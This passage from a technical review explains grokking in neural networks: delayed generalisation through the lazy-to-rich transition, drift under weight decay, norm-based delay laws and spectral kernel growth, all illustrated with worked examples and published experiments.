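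With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, linear functions have an eigenvalue of 0.01 and need about 100 examples. For the quadratic target, the formula in the main text implies about 10,000 examples, and the derivation implies 20,000. The number is large because a quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 coefficients, and a kernel with no preferred direction has to estimate them all. But the 100 coordinates of β determine the whole target, and a network can use this by turning its features towards β. Earlier theory, for networks that see fresh examples at every step, suggests that the number of examples such a network needs grows roughly in proportion to D, which would mean hundreds here.

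Delayed generalisation is possible when the amount of data falls between these two requirements, so that the network can learn the target only if its features change. Kumar and colleagues trained on 50, 120 and 500 examples of the task. The network never generalised with 50 examples and grokked with 120, while with 500 the test loss fell along with the training loss.

### Where the test error comes from

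The average squared error on new inputs is the sum of three terms:

| Source of error | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Variance: the quadratic part has the wrong overall size | ¼(\|β\|²/D − κε Tr M/D)² |
| Misalignment: the features point in the wrong directions | ‖κεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) |
| Linear modes: the output has a linear part that the target lacks | κ²\|w̄\|²/D |

Here Tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

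Misalignment matters most. Suppose a network with D = 100 gets the overall size right and has no linear part, but still spreads its features evenly over all directions. Its error is 66% of the error from always predicting zero. A network with fixed features can learn the overall size from a few hundred examples, because the size depends only on the length of x, and that function has a fairly large eigenvalue. It would need thousands more examples to remove the remaining two-thirds of the error.

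In a run without weight decay, the test loss rose at first because the network was fitting its training examples with linear functions. Gradient descent learns these first because their eigenvalue is 200 times larger in the example above. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 epochs, the features began to align with β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. Any accurate solution to this task must have aligned features, so the evidence for the theory is the timing of the alignment, which began well after the training loss had fallen.

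### Changing the output scale

If late feature learning causes the delay, slowing feature learning should lengthen the delay. Varying the output scale κ tests this directly. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by κ². Because the gradient grows in proportion to κ, the weights then move at a speed proportional to 1/κ, while the outputs initially change at the same speed for any κ. A larger κ therefore slows feature learning relative to fitting the training data.

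In the regression task, increasing κ steadily lengthened the delay. A small κ removed it, and a very large one left the network with the poor solution that its initial features provide. These runs used plain gradient descent without weight decay, so neither a special optimiser nor shrinking weights can explain the result. The experiments also confirmed that the output scale and the scale of the starting weights, σ, are interchangeable in a two-layer network. The product σ²κ controlled both the relative movement of the weights and the final test loss.

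On MNIST, Kumar and colleagues kept Liu and colleagues' enlarged starting weights and removed the delay in generalisation by lowering κ to 0.0001. Large weights therefore don't have to shrink before a network can generalise. This fits the view that large starting weights delay generalisation by keeping the network in the kernel regime.

The output scale κ also controlled the delay in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, where setting κ = 0.15 nearly eliminated it. At κ = 0.5, raising the weight decay λ from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising κ to 1.4 brought it back.

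The transformer results are harder to interpret. When Kumar and colleagues compared the transformer with its linearised model, the two diverged early in training, even though the transformer still grokked. The output scale must therefore have affected the delay in some way other than by keeping the transformer close to its linearised model. Kumar and colleagues accept that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed feature learning but not necessary. If the transformer runs divided the learning rate by κ², weight decay would also have shrunk the weights more slowly per step, which could explain part of the longer delay.

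The timing of grokking does little to separate these explanations. Kumar and colleagues point out that weight decay changes the NTK at a rate proportional to λ, so their theory predicts that the delay shrinks as 1/λ, as it tends to in experiments. But *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that models with fixed features follow the same law. It instead uses interventions and measures the kernel directly, scaling it to remove changes in its overall size.

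### Changing the labels

The account also predicts that the delay should depend on how well the initial features suit the labels. Kumar and colleagues measure this with the kernel-task alignment

yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ |y|²)

where y is the list of labels and K₀ is the matrix of initial NTK entries for every pair of examples. For two examples, let K₀ have 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The labels (1, 1) have an alignment of 0.95, and the labels (1, −1) have an alignment of 0.32. This kernel treats the two inputs as similar, so it suits labels that agree.

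To vary the alignment alone, Kumar and colleagues kept the inputs and the network fixed and used eigenvectors of the initial NTK matrix as labels. They ranked the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest:

| Eigenvector used as labels | Initial alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | High | Immediate generalisation |
| 70th | Lower | Delayed generalisation |
| 100th | Lowest | No generalisation |

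With more data, some tasks that had failed became learnable after a delay, and with still more data the delay disappeared. Low alignment therefore produces grokking only when the training set is large enough for the network to find better features but too small for it to generalize with its initial ones.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of poor initial features from that of a hard task, because labels from a low-ranking eigenvector may be difficult for any network to learn. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem in another intervention by keeping the labels the same and adding a small part of the final solution to the regression network's starting weights. This raised the alignment, and the early rise in test loss disappeared.

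In the regression task, a smaller ε, which means poorer initial features, lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss. The distance the weights must move to fit the labels with nearly fixed features is roughly √(yᵀK₀⁻¹y). If y is an eigenvector of K₀, dividing its eigenvalue by 200 makes this distance about 14 times longer. The weights then move too far for the linearised model to remain accurate, so the network has to learn new features. A network with slightly better initial features can fit the labels without learning new ones, and ends up with a worse solution.

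### Grokking while the weights grow

Kumar and colleagues saw a two-layer network grok modular addition while its weights grew. The network had 100 hidden units and trained on 90% of the addition table for p = 23, with squared error and no weight decay. The weight norm also rose in the quadratic regression task.

The modular addition result is only weak evidence against circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues compare circuits that produce the same scores, but during this plateau the scores were still growing towards their targets. Larger scores require larger weights, so the weight norm could rise even if the generalising circuit were more efficient.

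The delay was also modest. In one such run, training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 2,000, and test accuracy did so between about epochs 3,000 and 4,000. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, the two times differed by a factor of about 1,000. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which did not grok without weight decay, was trained with cross-entropy and an adaptive optimiser on only 30% of the table. No experiment has isolated which of these differences matters.

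### Can regression grok without weight decay?

Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Yet they cite the results of Kumar and colleagues as evidence of grokking without it. These claims seem to contradict each other because the two groups mean different things by fitting the training data.

Boursier and colleagues study gradient flow that converges to a point where the training loss has zero gradient, typically with zero loss. With squared error, a network can reach such a point with finite weights. Without weight decay, the weights then stop moving, so the test loss cannot improve. With cross-entropy, the weights keep moving.

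In Kumar and colleagues' modular addition runs, the training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%, and it continued to fall. They define grokking in loss as a pattern in which training loss falls early and test loss falls only later. This definition doesn't require the training loss to reach zero first.

A small training loss does not always mean that the weights have almost finished moving. Suppose that near the zero-loss set the loss has a curvature of at least m in every direction in which it curves at all. Under gradient flow, the weights can then travel a further distance of at most

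√(2𝓛/m)

where 𝓛 is the remaining training loss. If 𝓛 = 0.0001 and m = 1, that distance is 0.014. If m is also 0.0001, the limit is 1.4, which could be enough to change the features completely. A long delay in regression therefore requires some directions in which the training loss is nearly flat.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model that shows both outcomes. Each label is +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals the label multiplied by a small number s. The other d inputs, which form the list z, are random noise unrelated to the label. The model is

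f(x) = uvx₁ + w·z

where x₁ is the core feature. Training uses squared error on n examples. The noise inputs let the model fit its training labels quickly, but only the core feature helps on new examples. Its contribution to the output is θ = suv times the label, and θ grows slowly because s is small.

With n = 400 and d = 360, the noise inputs can account for only about 90% of the variation in the labels. That is enough to classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, but it leaves a tenth of the squared error. This residual makes θ grow along an S-shaped curve with the time scale

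1 / (2s(1 − d/n))

For s = 0.01, the time scale is 500. If θ starts at 0.01 and there is no weight decay, Gning and Dohmatob's formula gives a time of about 3,100 for test accuracy to reach 95%. The delay also appears in the squared error, so it is not an artefact of measuring accuracy. When the noise weights are fully fitted and θ is still small, the squared error on new examples is about ten times that of always answering zero, and it falls only as θ grows.

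When d is larger than n, the model can use the noise inputs to fit every training label exactly. The residual then disappears, θ stops growing, and test accuracy stays near chance, so the model fails to grok. It does grok when the early fit is good but incomplete.

Weight decay can even be harmful in this model. With s = 0.01 and d = 360, any λ above about 0.00017 prevents test accuracy from reaching 95%, because a weak core feature needs large values of u and v, and the penalty keeps them small.

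The conflict is therefore mostly about definitions. Under gradient flow without weight decay, a regression model cannot grok after fitting the training data exactly, because its weights have stopped changing. It can grok after an approximate fit, which is what most experimenters observe, since they judge the fit by accuracy or by a loss curve that looks flat. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) traces to a blog post the older claim that grokking on modular addition requires regularization. That claim fails for the same reason, at least for networks trained with squared error.

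Accuracy can also create a false impression of grokking in regression, because the experimenter must choose how close to the target an answer has to be to count as correct. Kumar and colleagues reanalysed the task from Liu and colleagues in which one network imitates another. Training and test loss fell together throughout, yet accuracy showed a dramatic delay with some thresholds and none with others. *To Grok Grokking* notes that test loss in regression typically declines smoothly, with no clear plateau. Loss curves are therefore better evidence of grokking in regression, and they do show a delay in the quadratic task.

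### Why fixed features fail at modular addition

The quadratic task is artificial, so it matters why fixed features are also unsuitable for modular addition. The proof by Mohamadi and colleagues relies on the symmetry of modular addition.

The inputs are arbitrary symbols and the starting weights are random and independent, so renaming the symbols doesn't change how well the network learns on average. This holds even if we rename the values of a, b and the answer c separately, which turns the addition table into a scrambled one with no visible arithmetic. A method with this property is called permutation-equivariant, and the network's initial NTK also has this property.

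This severely constrains a kernel method, whose prediction is always a weighted sum of the functions K(·, xᵢ), one for each of the n training inputs. The labels affect only the weights, so the same n functions must be used for all the scrambled tables.

The table can be written as a function of the triple (a, b, c) that equals p if a + b = c mod p and zero otherwise. After we subtract their average value, the scrambled tables spread evenly over a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions, so n functions can account for at most n/(p − 1)³ of the variation on average. Mohamadi and colleagues prove a looser version of this limit, in which the expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero unless the training set contains at least a constant fraction of all p³ triples.

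In ordinary modular addition, each training pair supplies p triples, one for every possible answer. With p = 113 and 30% of the pairs used for training, fixed features can account for at most about 31% of the variation over the whole table. This is hardly better than a lookup table that stores the training cells and gives the average value everywhere else, which would account for 30%.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network can still reach zero training loss with its initial NTK. Together with the limit on generalisation, this result explains why a network in the kernel regime would memorise the table and fail to generalise. The two results also help to explain why numerical inputs removed the delay for AlquBoj and colleagues. Renaming numerical inputs changes the task, so the limit no longer applies.

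The proof bounds squared error, not accuracy. A model that gave the right answer a score of 0.05 and every other answer 0.04 would have perfect accuracy despite a large squared error. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit holds for classification errors.

### What small weights make possible

For networks that have left the kernel regime, Mohamadi and colleagues prove guarantees based on the largest absolute value of any weight. They chose this measure because earlier theory links it to AdamW, the optimiser in many grokking experiments. In the version of the task with triples, they consider any network with at least 8p hidden units that fits its training data exactly and whose largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Relative to always answering zero, its squared error is at most of order

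(p²/n) log³ n

So the number of triples needed grows only slightly faster than p², out of p³ in total. For ordinary classification, a large margin relative to the largest weight gives a similar guarantee with about p^(5/3) pairs out of p², ignoring logarithmic factors.

The argument has two parts. First, networks with small weights can represent only a limited range of functions, so one that fits enough examples is likely to be right on unseen examples too. Second, Mohamadi and colleagues show that small weights are enough to solve the task by constructing a network from Fourier waves, with 8p hidden units and no weight larger than 1. Duplicating the hidden units allows even smaller weights.

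These guarantees describe growth with p and are too loose for networks of the usual size. At p = 113, with 30% of the triples, (p²/n) log³ n is about 65, so the bound on the squared error is useless even before multiplying by its unknown constant. In experiments, however, gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight found solutions that generalised, and the largest weight did not grow with p.

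Neither theorem shows that gradient descent moves from a bad kernel solution to a good solution with small weights. In January 2026, *To Grok Grokking* still listed a complete proof of grokking through the lazy-to-rich transition as an open problem.

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore tested the transition by measuring the NTK during training. In their two-layer networks, the NTK changed little until the network had fitted its training data, then changed by orders of magnitude more. Smaller starting weights shortened the delay, and small enough ones removed it, but training became slower. Mohamadi and colleagues report that simple transformers also leave the kernel regime only after fitting their data, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that a transformer soon diverged from its linearised model.

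The two findings may be compatible, because they rest on different tests. In the theory of Lyu and colleagues, a network whose weights have shrunk a lot no longer matches its original linearised model but still relies on its initial features. Mohamadi and colleagues measured the total change in the NTK, which also increases if the weights grow without changing direction, so part of the large change after fitting could come from such growth.

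### The ratio of weights to targets

Output scale, starting weights and the size of the targets all affect the delay, and Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, combine them into one number. They use a layerwise linear model, which has two layers of weights but no nonlinear activation:

f(x) = (x/Z) Σ aᵢbᵢ

The target is Sx, and increasing Z scales down the output. The weight-to-target ratio is Σ₀/S, where

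Σ₀ = (1/Z) Σ ½(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

at the start of training. Although the output is linear in x, training is not a linear process, because each aᵢ sets the speed at which its partner bᵢ changes and vice versa.

Suppose that every weight starts at 1 or −1 and that the initial output is zero. Half of the products aᵢbᵢ then have the same sign as the target and half have the opposite sign. By the end of training, gradient flow has multiplied the helpful products by a factor γ and divided the unhelpful ones by the same factor:

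γ = S/Σ₀ + √(1 + (S/Σ₀)²)

| Weight-to-target ratio | Helpful products | Unhelpful products |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Multiplied by 1.1 | Multiplied by 0.9 |
| 0.1 | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplied by 0.05 |

Both networks fit the target exactly. The network with the high ratio needs only small adjustments spread over all the products, as in the kernel regime, while the one with the low ratio needs large changes, which strengthen the useful products and nearly eliminate the rest.

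This suggests that larger targets, smaller inputs, smaller starting weights or a smaller output scale would each shorten the plateau. Nam and colleagues tried each change on a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with starting weights five times their usual size and a small amount of weight decay. All four changes removed or shortened the delay.

The model cannot grok, because it trains on the whole distribution of inputs and has no separate test error. It shows when features change, but not whether the change improves generalisation. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that features can change without improving generalisation, citing image classifiers that form highly organised features even when trained on random labels, and the misgrokking example of Lyu and colleagues.

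The total size of the weights doesn't determine which regime a network is in either. If one layer starts with much larger weights than the other, the larger layer barely moves, and training can be nearly linear even when the ratio is low. In networks with nonlinear activations, it also matters which layer is larger, because training the earlier layers changes the features, while training only the last layer leaves them fixed. Nam and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunin and colleagues in which reducing the starting variance of only the embeddings, which make up less than 6% of the parameters, made a one-layer transformer grok much sooner.

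## Slow drift among solutions that fit the training data

A network trained with squared error and no weight decay stops changing once gradient flow has fitted its targets exactly. With weight decay, the weights keep changing, but they cannot all shrink freely because that would spoil the fit. Boursier and colleagues prove that when weight decay is weak, the network first fits the data, then drifts along the zero-loss set in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest.

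### A fast fit followed by a slow drift

Write 𝓛 for the training loss without its penalty. The weights start at a fixed point w₀ and follow

dw/dt = −∇𝓛(w) − λw

The theorem describes the limit as λ goes to zero. Over any fixed period, the weights approach the path they would take without weight decay. The gap between the two paths at time t is at most of order λte^(ct), where c bounds how quickly the gradient changes. The gap stays small up to times of order log(1/λ), by which point the network is close to the exact fit it would reach without weight decay. For λ = 10⁻³, log(1/λ) is about 7, while 1/λ is 1,000.

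To see the drift, we measure time in units of 1/λ, so that s = λt. The equation becomes

dw/ds = −w − (1/λ)∇𝓛(w)

As λ shrinks, the factor 1/λ makes the loss gradient hold the weights ever closer to the zero-loss set. The pull of weight decay has one part perpendicular to the set and another along it. The loss gradient cancels the perpendicular part, which leaves

dw/ds = −P(w)w

Here P(w) is the projection onto the directions tangent to the set. Moving slightly in any of these directions leaves every training output unchanged, to first order. Boursier and colleagues call the resulting motion a Riemannian gradient flow, which means steepest descent (here on ½‖w‖²) constrained to a curved surface.

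The proof tracks Φ(w), the endpoint that training would reach from w if weight decay were switched off. All points on a training path without weight decay have the same endpoint, so only weight decay, not the loss gradient, can change Φ(w). Near the zero-loss set, w and Φ(w) are almost equal, so the motion of the endpoint closely matches the motion of the weights.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, independently reached much the same conclusion. Musat shows that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the zero-loss set as the weights approach it, so the gradient keeps the weights near the set but doesn't move them along it. The drift along the set is deterministic, unlike the random walk that Millidge proposed, so two runs that start from the same weights follow the same path.

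Because the drift takes a time of order 1/λ, the order of the two limits matters:

- If λ goes to zero first and time then goes to infinity, the weights end at the first exact fit.
- If time goes to infinity first and λ then goes to zero, they end where the drift ends.

Weight decay, however weak, takes effect if the run is long enough. Boursier and colleagues equate grokking with the case where the two endpoints differ. An experimenter who lowers λ without lengthening the run may therefore see only the first endpoint and wrongly conclude that the network cannot generalise.

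The time scale agrees with the transition at (1/λ) log α found by Lyu and colleagues, because log α is a constant when the starting weights are fixed. But the drift theorem doesn't require large starting weights or a homogeneous network.

### Three weights and one training example

Musat illustrates the drift with the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, trained on the single input (1, 1, 1) with target 3. The intended rule is to add the three inputs, which requires the weights (1, 1, 1). However, any weights that sum to 3 fit the example exactly. These solutions form a plane, and many routes along it would reduce the norm of the weights.

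Suppose training starts from the weights (3, 0, −1), where the prediction is 2. The loss gradient always changes the three weights by equal amounts, so they first reach about (3.33, 0.33, −0.67). If the loss is half the squared error, the training error falls as e^(−3t) and reaches 1% of its initial value at a time of about 1.5.

Weight decay then pulls the weights by −λ(3.33, 0.33, −0.67). The average of the three numbers in brackets is 1, so the part of the pull that would take the weights off the plane is −λ(1, 1, 1). The prediction settles below 3 by about λ, which is just enough for the loss gradient to cancel this part. The remaining pull is

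−λ(2.33, −0.67, −1.67)

which points straight at (1, 1, 1). The distance to that point shrinks as e^(−λt), so with λ = 10⁻³ it takes about 4,600 time units to fall to 1%. That is 3,000 times as long as the fit took. (Musat's penalty is twice as large for the same λ, which halves the drift time.)

The squared norm falls from 11.67 to 3, but not every weight shrinks. The second weight grows from 0.33 to 1, and the third passes through zero and also ends at 1.

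This drift reduces the norm of the weights, which helps only when the solution that generalises has small weights. If the test inputs have independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared test error is the squared distance from the correct weights, and this error falls from 8.67 to zero during the drift. If the correct rule were instead 3x₁, with weights (3, 0, 0), the training example would be the same and so would the drift, but the test error would rise from 0.67 to 6. Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns only optimisation and does not imply a better test loss.

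### Where the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the path without weight decay stays bounded. The exact fits must form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leaves the surface. Under these conditions, as λ goes to zero, the final weights approach KKT points of the problem of minimising the norm on the surface.

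The theorem doesn't cover classification when the network can classify every training example correctly. Without weight decay, cross-entropy then makes the weights grow forever, so they never reach a point where the drift could start. Weight decay keeps them finite, but the size at which they settle grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers classification because it concerns the direction of the weights rather than their position.

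This excludes many grokking experiments, including Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which was trained with cross-entropy. The drift may still describe them approximately, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Matrix completion and a fit to ten points

Boursier and colleagues tested the drift on a 20 × 20 table of rank 3, with half of its entries visible. They modelled the table as UVᵀ, where U and V each have ten columns, so the model could represent any table of rank up to 10. They drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution and set weight decay to λ = 10⁻³.

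The model fitted the visible entries by about time 1, but with too many large singular values, which measure the strengths of the rank-1 patterns that make up a table. From about time 100, all but three of the singular values decayed towards zero, and the remaining three approached the true values. By about time 10,000, the model had recovered the whole table. As with Lyu and colleagues' multiplication table, the pull towards small weights favours a low rank.

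The theorem describes the drift towards this solution but does not show that training reaches it. A 20 × 20 table of rank 3 has only 111 degrees of freedom, so small changes to U and V at the smallest weights that produce the true table can alter the 200 visible entries in at most 111 independent ways. The set of exact fits therefore need not be a smooth surface at those weights. Boursier and colleagues leave convergence to such singular points as an open problem.

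Musat proves that almost every choice of targets avoids singular points. This does not help here, because the targets for which grokking is most interesting are seldom typical, and a table with an exact low-rank pattern is one of the rare exceptions.

A second experiment used a two-layer ReLU network, which the theorem also doesn't cover because the network is not smooth. Boursier and colleagues drew ten points from a curve made of three ReLU units and fitted them with a network of 100 units, again with λ = 10⁻³. The training loss was nearly zero by time 1, but the network generalised poorly. The norm began to fall around time 1,000, and by about time 100,000 the network generalised much better while still fitting the ten points. Theory suggests that fits with small weights have few kinks, as the true curve does.

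Large starting weights may have a practical advantage in these problems. Boursier and colleagues note that very small starting weights can lead directly to a good solution, but that training may then be slow or reach a poor fit. Using large weights to fit the data quickly, followed by a slow drift, could be a reasonable compromise.

### Learning features with no training error

In the three-weight model, the features stay fixed and the drift changes only how the model combines them. Musat tested whether the same drift can also build the features needed for modular addition, by simulating a two-layer network that fits its training data exactly at every step.

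In the simulation, W₁ holds the embeddings. Whenever they change, the second layer W₂ immediately becomes the smallest one that still fits every training pair. The embeddings then move so as to reduce

‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²

Better embeddings allow smaller weights in the second layer, so the penalty on W₂ also leads to changes in the features. This is close to the idea of circuit efficiency, but Musat derives the path from one solution to the other instead of comparing two finished circuits.

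Musat ran the simulation for addition mod 37, with 512 hidden units and 70% of the distinct pairs for training. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, which corresponds to a time of 2/λ. The embeddings developed circles like those in trained networks. A network can therefore learn useful features during the plateau even with no training error left, at least when the second layer adapts instantly.

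Musat compared the predicted direction with the weight updates of five small ReLU networks during ordinary training on addition mod 11 with squared error. The two agreed best while the networks were grokking. The test set contained only seven pairs, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the updates than about generalisation.

### Predicting the delay from two norms

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* tries to turn the drift into a formula for the length of the plateau. Its derivation starts from the fact that the loss gradient is zero on the zero-loss set, so that each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. The squared norm then shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, and the time it takes to fall from its value at memorisation to its value after generalisation is

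(1/2ηλ) log(‖w_mem‖²/‖w_post‖²)

The published law keeps this form but leaves the constant factor open.

However, shrinking all the weights in proportion would change the outputs and take the network off the zero-loss set. Boursier and colleagues' projection removes the part of the movement that would do this. In the three-weight example with λ = 10⁻³, the formula predicts that the squared norm will fall from 11.67 to 3 in 680 time units. It is actually still 5.2 at that time, and the weights have covered only half the distance to (1, 1, 1). The formula gets the order of magnitude right, but the true delay depends on how close the weights must come before the test answers count as correct.

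Measurements are consistent with this. In one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 97 with AdamW, the squared norm approached its final level at a rate of 0.0014 per step. The paper compares this with ηλ = 0.001 and concludes that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage by about 40%. But weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ = 0.002, so the measured rate was about 30% slower. The training loss could explain the difference if its gradient opposed the shrinkage.

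The experiments comprised 293 runs, and the paper reports strong correlations between predicted and measured delays. A correlation can be high even when the predicted changes are too small, so it is worth comparing their sizes:

| Change in the experiment | Predicted increase in delay | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus lowered from 127 to 53 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times |
| Multiplication instead of addition, mod 97 | 1.2 times | 3.5 times |
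| Weight decay λ lowered from 1 to 0.1 | 8.5 times | About 12 times |
| Learning rate lowered from 0.002 to 0.0001 | 20 times, if the norms stay the same | About 120 times (total time to generalise) |

The delay changed in the predicted direction each time, but always by more than the law implies. The longer delay for multiplication is particularly puzzling because, without zero, multiplication mod 97 is the same task as addition mod 96 with the symbols renamed. The two should be about equally hard for a network that receives arbitrary symbols to learn. The paper attributes the longer delay to the richer structure of multiplication tables, but this equivalence makes that explanation doubtful.

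No run with λ at 0.01 or below generalised within 15,000 steps. The paper takes this as evidence that weak weight decay leaves no gap between the two norms. However, extrapolating from λ = 0.1 gives a delay of more than 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01, so these runs probably ended too early to show generalisation. Only three of ten runs generalised with λ = 2, and none did with λ = 5.

The paper also claims to prove that a delay requires a larger norm at memorisation than after generalisation. As a general rule, this is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Truong, Doan and colleagues. They held the norm fixed after memorisation, so the ratio of the two norms was 1 and its logarithm zero, yet their networks still generalised late. However, their intervention falls outside the dynamics that the proof assumes.

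None of the 15 runs on sparse parity showed a delay, and the norm rose by 60–100% after memorisation. This is consistent with the law, although Merrill and colleagues saw a plateau on sparse parity with a different set-up.

The formula also does not show whether a network will memorise the training data at all. When the experimenters replaced AdamW with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and kept λ = 1, weight decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network could fit the data. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem with plain gradient descent by using much weaker weight decay.

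### Shortcut learning and the failure of 1/λ scaling

Truong and Truong, who also led the work on the delay law, applied the same formula to shortcut learning in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026). A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that happens to accompany the correct label, such as the background of a photograph. They proposed that shortcuts need larger weights than genuine features, and that weight decay therefore removes them after a delay proportional to 1/λ.

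They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and made the colour match the class in 95% of the training images. Across seven weight decay strengths λ from 0.001 to 1, the correlation between the delay and 1/λ was −0.43, when it should have been strongly positive. Weak weight decay also did not leave the network stuck relying on border colour. Accuracy on images without borders was 58–69% at the two or three weakest settings, 55–58% at intermediate ones and 26–44% at the strongest.

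One reason may be that this task does not match the theory of drift. A network that looked only at the border would misclassify about 5% of the training images, so it would not be on the zero-loss set. The error on those images would push it to learn other features, regardless of the weight decay.

When the border always matched the class, both the shortcut and the genuine features could fit the training data. This is closer to the situation in the theorem, but accuracy without borders stayed at chance (10%). Either training ended too soon or the shortcut needed smaller weights than the genuine features, in which case weight decay would favour it. Truong and Truong define the shortcut as having the larger norm, but give it the smaller norm when they explain why networks find it first.

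The 1/λ scaling also did not hold on two standard datasets. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task was to detect smiling and the possible shortcut was blond hair. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images fell slightly, from 89% to 87%, as λ rose from 0.001 to 1, and there was no sudden improvement whose timing the scaling could predict. In Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group stayed below 10% at every λ.

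Truong and Truong attribute these failures to the absence of a condition they call clean norm separation. It requires a single measure that distinguishes the shortcut from the genuine features, changes steadily with the norm, and switches sharply compared with the predicted delay. This explanation is weak because one can check the last requirement only after seeing whether a sharp transition occurred.

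Their comparison of network designs gives a more direct reason to doubt that the total norm is enough. They trained the same 18-layer image classifier with two methods of normalising its internal values. The squared norm fell from its peak by 66% with batch normalisation and 67% with group normalisation, but accuracy on images without borders was 78% and 51% respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap this large suggests that two networks can lose about the same share of their norm and still rely on very different features.

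## How leftover training error makes useful features grow

Weight decay shrinks useful and useless weights alike, so a falling norm does not explain how a network comes to rely on better features. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) argue that the training error that weight decay prevents the network from removing keeps changing the features during the plateau and strengthens those the task requires. *Grokking modular arithmetic* had similarly suggested that once the training loss is low enough, the network can reduce it further only by learning the right features.

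### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Take a homogeneous network of degree L, trained by gradient flow on half the sum of the squared errors plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Let f be the list of its outputs on the training data and y the list of targets, so the residual is r = f − y. The loss gradient changes the outputs at the rate −Kr, where K is the NTK. Weight decay changes them at the rate −Lλf, because shrinking every weight by 1% shrinks the output by about L%. Together these give

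dr/dt = −Kr − Lλ(r + y)

Now suppose that K stays fixed, and consider one of its eigenvectors. This is a pattern of outputs across the training examples, and its eigenvalue Λ measures how quickly gradient descent can produce the pattern. If y now stands for the target's component along this pattern, the residual settles at

r = −y · Lλ/(Λ + Lλ)

The minus sign means the output falls short of its target. With L = 2 and λ = 0.01, the missing fraction is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, when Λ = 1, and 0.02/0.04, or 50%, when Λ = 0.02. The largest relative errors therefore remain in the patterns that the current features represent worst. The three-weight model in the previous section has L = 1, Λ = 3 and y = 3, so the formula gives a shortfall of about λ, as found there.

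Even a 50% shortfall is compatible with perfect training accuracy, because halving every score changes no prediction.

The λ in this formula is defined for a loss that sums the squared errors. Most experiments average them instead, which makes the same penalty much stronger relative to the loss. In one of Pracher and colleagues' runs, a weight decay of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a normalised λ of about 2.9.

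### How the residual enlarges the kernel

The formula treats the NTK as fixed, but the residual also changes the weights on which the NTK depends. The toy model f = uv, with input 1 and target y, shows how. Its NTK is Λ = u² + v², and under gradient flow

dΛ/dt = −4uvr − 2λΛ

If the output is positive but too small, r is negative and the first term makes the kernel grow. The weights have to grow to raise the output, and larger weights make the output more sensitive to further changes in the weights. The second term is weight decay, which shrinks the kernel.

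The residual does not always make the kernel grow. If u = 1, v = −1 and the target is positive, the first term is negative, so the residual initially shrinks the kernel as well.

A wide network has many such patterns, and each can affect the others. Pracher and colleagues simplify the problem by following a single Fourier wave that is present in the modular addition table. For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, which has L = 2, they obtain

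dr/dt ≈ −(Λ + 2λ)r − 2λy

dΛ/dt ≈ −ar − 2λΛ

Here Λ is the strength of the NTK along the wave, and the coupling a says how strongly the residual changes that strength. In the toy model, a = 4uv. When a is positive, the residual enlarges the kernel, and the larger kernel then reduces the residual. The two effects balance at

Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay)

If the targets do not contain the wave, y and Λ* are both zero, and weight decay removes the feature. This fits the experiment in which He and colleagues saw weight decay remove the weaker frequencies from each neuron.

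### The time scale and the limit on weight decay

If the residual settles much faster than the kernel changes, the two equations reduce to one:

dΛ/dt = 2λ[ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

For small λ, useful features grow at a speed roughly proportional to λ, so their growth takes time of order 1/λ. Each gradient descent step advances time by the learning rate η, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Averaging the loss instead of summing it doesn't affect this result, because it changes the time per step and the normalised λ by opposite factors.

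Stronger weight decay speeds up growth but also lowers the final strength Λ*. Suppose the network generalises when Λ reaches a threshold Λ_g. It can do so only if

λ < (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g)

For an illustration, let ay = 1, let Λ start at 0.2, and let the threshold be 0.9. The limit on λ is then about 0.106, and the slow equation gives these times:

| λ | Final strength Λ* | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
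| 0.001 | 0.999 | 408 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 13 |
| 0.105 | 0.9005 | 18 |
| 0.11 | 0.896 | Never |

When weight decay is weak, increasing λ tenfold cuts the delay to about a ninth. Close to the limit, increasing λ further lengthens the delay because the kernel almost stops growing just below the threshold.

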